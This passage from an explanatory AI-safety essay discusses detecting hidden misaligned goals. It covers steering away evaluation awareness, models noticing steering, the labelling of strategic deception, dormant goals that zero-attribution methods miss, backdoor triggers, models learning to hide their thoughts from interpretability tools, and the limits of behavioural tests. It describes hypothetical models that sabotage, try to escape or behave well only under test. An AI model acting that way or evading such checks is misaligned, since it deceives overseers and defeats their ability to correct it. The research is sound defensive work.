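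The results also call for some caution because only one of the four directions had a clear effect on Opus 4.6. Two of the weaker ones came from prompts Hua's team wrote to contrast testing with deployment. If all four directions captured the same awareness, their effects should have been more alike. The effective direction may have differed from the others in how well it captured awareness of tests, or in what else it captured.

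Evidence from unsteered models is useful because it involves no intervention. Mythos Preview showed especially high rates of unverbalised awareness of being tested in some audit scenarios, such as those threatening it with shutdown. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on those scenarios and on others. This is evidence against the model's alignment depending strongly on that awareness, although the scenarios also differ in how much they tempt the model to misbehave, which could mask an effect.

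Another worry is that a model could notice the steering. A model that detects a change to its own activations has good evidence that someone is experimenting on it, which would restore the cue that the researchers meant to remove. In a study of whether this is possible, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, reason that a change should be easier to notice the further it takes the activations outside their usual range:

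detectability = α × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α is the steering strength, v is the steering direction, and Σ describes how activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. Doubling the strength doubles the detectability, and steering is easier to detect along directions in which activations normally vary little.

Researchers trained seven models to report whether someone had added a concept to their activations, and to name it. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training, named 71.2% correctly and raised no false alarms. Before this training, none of the seven detected more than 8.1%. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero when the concept was added at strengths below 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2.

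Training models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. The training also damaged some of the models. Gemma's score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. But a model could spoil a test of its behaviour without resisting steering, if it concluded that it was in an experiment and acted accordingly.

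Models detecting that they are being steered is a minor problem for present experiments, because they rarely do so without training. Even the trained models missed vectors that pointed in unfamiliar directions. The problem would become more serious if developers routinely steered models during training, because a model that detected the steering might earn more reward.

### Ablation as a test and ablation as a cure

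Marks and colleagues used ablation to fix their profession classifier, and they intended to keep the edited version. Anthropic's researchers use steering to test a model, changing it only for the length of an experiment so they can observe its behaviour, and then go back to the original.

Suppression used as a test can tolerate many more faults than suppression used as a cure. Removing only half of the awareness can still show that a model's behaviour depends on it. Damage to the model's other abilities doesn't matter much, provided that the controls can separate it from the effect being tested. Because nobody trains the edited model further, it has no chance to relearn the suppressed representation. A cure, however, has to satisfy the premises of recognition, concentration and completeness for as long as the model is in use.

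If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, permanently suppressing that awareness would stop it from behaving well. This would expose the fault without identifying the part of the model responsible, so developers would still have to repair it by other means.

Suppressing evaluation awareness could, however, help to check whether another intervention has worked. If developers ablate the features of a suspected goal and the model then behaves perfectly, they could suppress its evaluation awareness and run the same scenarios again. If the bad behaviour reappeared, the ablation would have failed. If it did not, they would have some evidence of success, but this would be weaker than it might seem, both for the reasons already given and because a model may misbehave only when it detects a specific sign of real deployment.

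### No balanced set for a goal

The removal of gender bias was easy to score on the balanced set. To score the removal of a deceptive goal the same way, developers would need cases they knew involved the goal and cases they knew didn't, including some of each in which the model's behaviour looked the same.

Nobody has a collection like that. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks the labelled examples needed even to evaluate a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a case qualifies depends on the system's beliefs and goals as well as on what it wrote.

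They illustrate the problem with three examples. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent, and would act differently against someone who couldn't be fooled. All three can leave someone with a false belief, but only the poker player is clearly deceiving strategically.

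Language models raise the same question. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself to judge. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It could have been planning to conceal something or have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but wouldn't label the case without further investigation.

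Prompts that ask for deception are no easier to label. Role-play is a problem here too, as it was in the party game, and Smith and colleagues show that some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may be honest in context.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and expect each to help but not to be enough. Researchers could label statements that a model believes to be false, which avoids judging its intentions but still requires knowing its beliefs. They could rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but not necessarily for future ones. Donnelly and colleagues' model organism shows how this could fail, because a modest amount of training removed most talk of evaluation from its reasoning. Researchers could also use model organisms,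 whose behaviour is known, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her.

Smith and colleagues recommend telling reflexes from strategy by varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour follows the model's beliefs. Suppressing evaluation awareness does this for one belief, that the model is being tested. For the loan model, researchers could change what it is told about the monitor. If it were writing harshly to get past the monitor, it should mention nationality openly once it believed the monitor was gone. If it had only learned a habit, it would presumably keep writing the same summaries.

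## Goals that are dormant or hidden

Changing what a model believes about its situation can expose a goal only if developers can find the right belief to change. SHIFT depends on a similar condition, the visibility premise, which requires the unwanted cognition to be active on the available data and readable. Gender met this condition, but a misaligned goal might be inactive on the available data and unreadable.

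### A goal with zero attribution

SHIFT ranks features by the effect of zeroing them, so it misses features that are already at zero and active features that the rest of the network isn't using at the time.

Suppose two hypothetical models write code, and s is each model's score for sabotaging a program. Both have a feature g for a goal that the sabotage would serve, and g is always 1. The waiting model also has a feature o, which is 1 when it detects a real opportunity, and the suspicious model instead has a feature t, which is 1 when it detects a test. Both o and t are otherwise 0.

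waiting model: s = −10 + 14 × g × o

suspicious model: s = −10 + 14 × g × (1 − t)

| | Waiting model | Suspicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Score in every test | −10 | −10 |
| Probability of sabotage in every test | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Change in score from zeroing g | 0 | 0 |
| Change in score from zeroing o or t | 0 | +14 |
| Score at a real opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of sabotage at a real opportunity | 98% | 98% |

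The goal is active in every test and will eventually cause the sabotage, yet its attribution is zero in both models. Averaging the gradient over ten points doesn't help, because the gradient for g is zero at all of them. In the suspicious model, the test feature t would be near the top of the list, and a judge could ask why it matters so much. In the waiting model, nothing related to the goal would appear on the list.

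A few real opportunities in the data would make little difference, because SHIFT averages effects over many inputs. If one input in 10,000 contained an opportunity, the average effect of g in the waiting model would be 14 / 10,000 = 0.0014, far below a cut-off of 0.1.

Developers could do better by ranking features by gradient alone. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the feature's activity, which is zero for o, but the gradient itself is 14 and shows what would happen if the feature became active. But the developers would have to know that sabotage was the output to watch. Many harmless features, such as one for a user asking for a deliberately broken program, would also have large gradients. The SAE would also need an entry for o, which it couldn't have learned if o was never active in its training data.

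### Whether a waiting model has to keep checking

Marks responds to the problem of dormancy by arguing that a model waiting for its chance must still work out whether the chance has come. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, described this kind of model on the podcast AXRP (2023). It constantly checks whether it would get away with murder. In training the answer is always no, but in deployment it finds a situation where the answer is yes. If the model never stops checking, the checking can be found even while the goal is dormant.

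Whether SHIFT would find it depends on how the model represents the answer. Marks's reply holds for the suspicious model, where "this is a test" is an active feature that suppresses the bad behaviour, so ablating it releases the behaviour. The reply fails for the waiting model, where the check is a detector that stays inactive until the opportunity arrives. A model that reasoned at length about each situation would probably leave other traces, such as features for monitoring or getting caught, even when it decided to behave, but a simple detector doesn't need that reasoning.

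Marks mentions a standard example of a trigger that developers couldn't fake: the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A model might wait to act on a dormant goal until it sees these factors, since they would be good evidence that it was in the far future or that AI had advanced enormously. If a prompt contains no long numbers, the model might have nothing to check.

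Well-behaved models also recognise tests, so even where a check is active, developers would still have to change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changed. Marks describes a version of this experiment that Tim Hua and Andrew Qin suggested. Suppose a model will try to escape only if it sees a way out and believes that the way out isn't a trap. Developers can write prompts that offer a way out, and many ordinary prompts don't look like traps, but developers can't write a convincing prompt that does both. They could instead offer the way out and edit the model's belief that it is a trap. This might well work on a suspicious model. If a model were waiting for the factors of RSA-2048, however, developers would first have to guess what it was waiting for.

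### Planted triggers

Researchers can study dormant behavior by deliberately putting it into a model. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently only when its input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (a theoretical research group), treats a model that behaves well only during training as a special kind of backdoored model. The trigger is any clue that training is over. The main difference from other backdoors is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, would have produced this one.

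A goal that is absent from the activations must still be stored in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a simple planted trigger can be read there without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary, and for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token came from the trigger phrase.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scores groups of prompts by how anomalous a model's activations are on them. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group containing the trigger stood out by at least 7 standard deviations. It also scored higher than groups of similar prompts that didn't quite meet the trigger condition. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter, these were calm messages about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other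 fiction. The anomaly appeared during training before the backdoor started to work.

Both methods had an easier target than a dormant goal. The weight-reading method looks for particular tokens, but a condition like "nobody is checking" could be expressed in many ways. The prompt-scoring method had the triggering prompts in its test pool, but a dormant goal might be triggered only by evidence that developers can't produce and so can't include.

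A trigger can also be hard to detect while it is active. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an eight-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French when it sees a certain nine-token Latin phrase. Even with the phrase present, probes trained to identify the language still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers. The signal travelled along directions that the model doesn't ordinarily use to process languages. Someone looking for a "French" feature in those layers would have missed it, though apparently no one had trained the model to hide it.

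### Training against the tools

Developers could make concealment much more likely by training a model against the tools they use to read its thoughts. Christiano argues that if they optimise a model so that it doesn't appear to think certain thoughts, it will learn to hide them. This is because training stops penalising the model if it no longer has the thought, but also if it has the thought in a form that the tool can't detect. Training can make a model's activations look harmless while its behaviour stays harmful.

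The gender experiment put no such pressure on Pythia-70M, because Marks and colleagues retrained only the probe. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty did apply this kind of pressure, and the misalignment eventually returned.

A tool that detects bad goals is safer to use for rejecting models than for training them. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 models have a bad goal, and the tool detects 9 of them with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 9, one of the remaining 91 models (1.1%) has a hidden bad goal. If they instead train the 9 until the tool no longer detects a bad goal, and this removes the goal half the time and hides it half the time, an average of 5.5 of the 100 models will have a bad goal that the tool misses. The developers would then be five times as likely to pick a bad model.

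Christiano still values reading a model's thoughts as a source of warnings, even if the method would stop working if used in training. He also thinks that it may be extremely hard for models to learn to hide their thoughts without such training, and that careful developers would probably notice them learning to do it.

Concealment can also be incomplete. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* includes eight models trained with a penalty for being readable by this kind of method. The trigger no longer ranked first when the method combined its readings from different parts of the network, but in all eight models it still ranked first in at least one part. To use this, a defender would have to know which part to trust.

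### When two mechanisms look the same

So far, we have assumed that a good enough tool could detect some difference between a bad mechanism and a good one. Christiano's ARC essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether this is always true. In the diamond vault example, a model may predict that the cameras will show the diamond because the diamond will be there or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. ARC hoped to tell these cases apart by detecting when the prediction was produced in an unusual way, even if nobody understood the details.

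The essay's best example of how this could fail comes from testing whether a number is prime. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, pick a random whole number a and check whether

aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n

For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8 instead of 2, so 15 is not prime. Every prime passes for every a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number with no repeated prime factors passes for every a if, for each prime factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so it passes automatically. 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers.

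If an AI system knows only the Fermat test and searches for a prime with a property that is rare among primes, it may well return a Carmichael number. Someone inspecting the system would find no "false prime" feature to ablate, because it does the same calculation for primes and Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a system that searched for plans predicted to look good could choose one that involved tampering, and nothing inside the system would distinguish that plan from one that didn't.

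Better tests can identify Carmichael numbers, so primes aren't a true counterexample, and Christiano knew of no case in which distinguishing the mechanisms was clearly infeasible. But mathematicians found those tests only in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test, so a training process might also find the weak test without the strong one. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and enough to rule out tampering.

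One reader objected that this is a gap in the system's knowledge, not an alignment problem, since the system can't tell the difference either. Christiano agreed that the situation would be very strange, but replied that the system could still search through plans until it found one that looked good because of tampering. The objection is stronger for a model that deliberately behaves well in tests. Such a model must distinguish tests from real opportunities, so the difference exists somewhere in its computation. But if it works like the waiting model, the difference may not appear in its activations until the opportunity arrives.

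### What passing every test can establish

If developers look only at behaviour, the limit is easier to prove. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes three assumptions:

1. Evaluators see the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. Models can respond to cues that are correlated with being tested.
3. At least two possible models, with different underlying aims, act identically in all the tested situations and differently in some others.

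The two models behave identically in those situations, so any set of test results is equally likely from either. No test limited to those situations can therefore show which model the evaluators have.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, since it supplies two models that the tests can't tell apart. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows what someone would have to deny to reject the conclusion. If developers had good reason to think that their training method never produces the bad model in such a pair, passing the tests would be much stronger evidence.

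The theorem applies even when an agent isn't scheming. In one illustration, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the bridge, so an agent that avoids lava and an agent that follows guardrails both pass. In deployment the guardrails are missing half the time, and the agent that follows them fails. The guardrails are a spurious cue, like the gendered words in the biographies.

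Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between testing and real use, and I is how much information the model's input contains about whether it is being tested. If the input lets a model guess correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most about 20 percentage points. If it lets the model guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. More realistic tests therefore help, but the limit concerns averages, so it can miss a goal that waits for something rare. If one deployed conversation in 10,000 contains an unmistakable sign that the model is in real use, the formula limits V to less than one percentage point, but the model could still do something catastrophic every time it saw the sign.

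Because the theorem covers only behaviour, Santos-Grueiro suggests that evidence from a model's internals might settle the question, but notes that nobody has established which internal features indicate robust alignment. If a goal is dormant, a model that has it and a model that doesn't may also have identical activations in every tested situation. Recording the activations would then add nothing, and the same proof would apply. Developers would have to read the weights or find an intervention that activates the dormant part.

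### Removing a flaw without finding it

Full access to a network's weights may not be enough to find a hidden backdoor. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that an attacker can plant one that no efficient procedure can detect, assuming certain standard forms of encryption are secure. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but ARC still takes the possibility seriously because most networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them.

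However, a flaw that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n, and that gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, pick a random number u and use the program three times to compute

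(x + u) + (y − u)

To add 7 and 5 modulo 100 with the random number u = 40, the program computes 7 + 40 = 47, then 5 − 40 = 65, then 47 + 65 = 12, so the random number cancels out. The program never computes 7 + 5 directly, so a flaw planted at that input has no effect. If its errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with 101 different random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 1%.

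Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose correct answers come close to one of three kinds of function.

| Correct answers are close to | How to remove the flaw |
|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, which is a weighted sum of products of inputs with no small weights. Shallow decision trees are an example. | Query the model to find out which products matter, then estimate their weights from fresh, trustworthy examples. |
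| A linear function of numerical inputs | Query the model at two random points in line with the input of interest and extrapolate. Repeat and take the median. |
| A polynomial of low degree d | Do the same with d + 1 points on a line. |

The proofs assume that the model is accurate on most inputs and that the inputs are spread uniformly over a known range. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, for arbitrary inputs, querying a suspect model is essentially no better than learning from random examples, and the developers might as well train a new one.

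Language models don't meet these conditions. People's prompts are far from a uniform sample, and nobody has shown that good answers to them are close to any of these functions. An addition can be split into random additions, but there is no known way to split "review this code for security flaws" into random requests whose answers determine the answer to the original. Errors also grow quickly. For a linear function with 500 inputs, the basic method guarantees a given accuracy only if the suspect model is 10,000 times as accurate on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and suggest looking for broader classes of functions and using the model's weights, which their methods don't do.

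Even if it worked on language models, this approach would only complement SHIFT. It removes rare flaws, which SHIFT's ranking would miss, from a model that is right on ordinary inputs. It would not remove the classifier's gender bias, because it preserves behaviour on ordinary inputs and the classifier relied on gender for ordinary biographies.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and three co-authors, covers a much wider range of functions. In their version, the trigger is chosen at random. A defender with unlimited computing power can train several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and take a majority vote. The new models mostly won't learn the flaw, because the samples will rarely include the trigger. This works if the suspect model differs from the original rarely enough, relative to how complicated the functions are. They show that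 a defender with realistic computing power cannot succeed once the functions are rich enough for their workings to be disguised.

ARC doubts that the majority-vote method would work on a deceptive model. The trigger for a hidden goal wouldn't be random, because it would depend on the model's reasoning about when to act. Training new models might also produce the same goal again, for whatever reason it arose the first time. But developers, unlike the victim of a planted backdoor, can observe the whole training process. In the cryptographic constructions, anyone who has the attacker's secret key can easily detect the backdoor, and ARC suggests that records of how a model was trained might similarly help developers detect a hidden goal.
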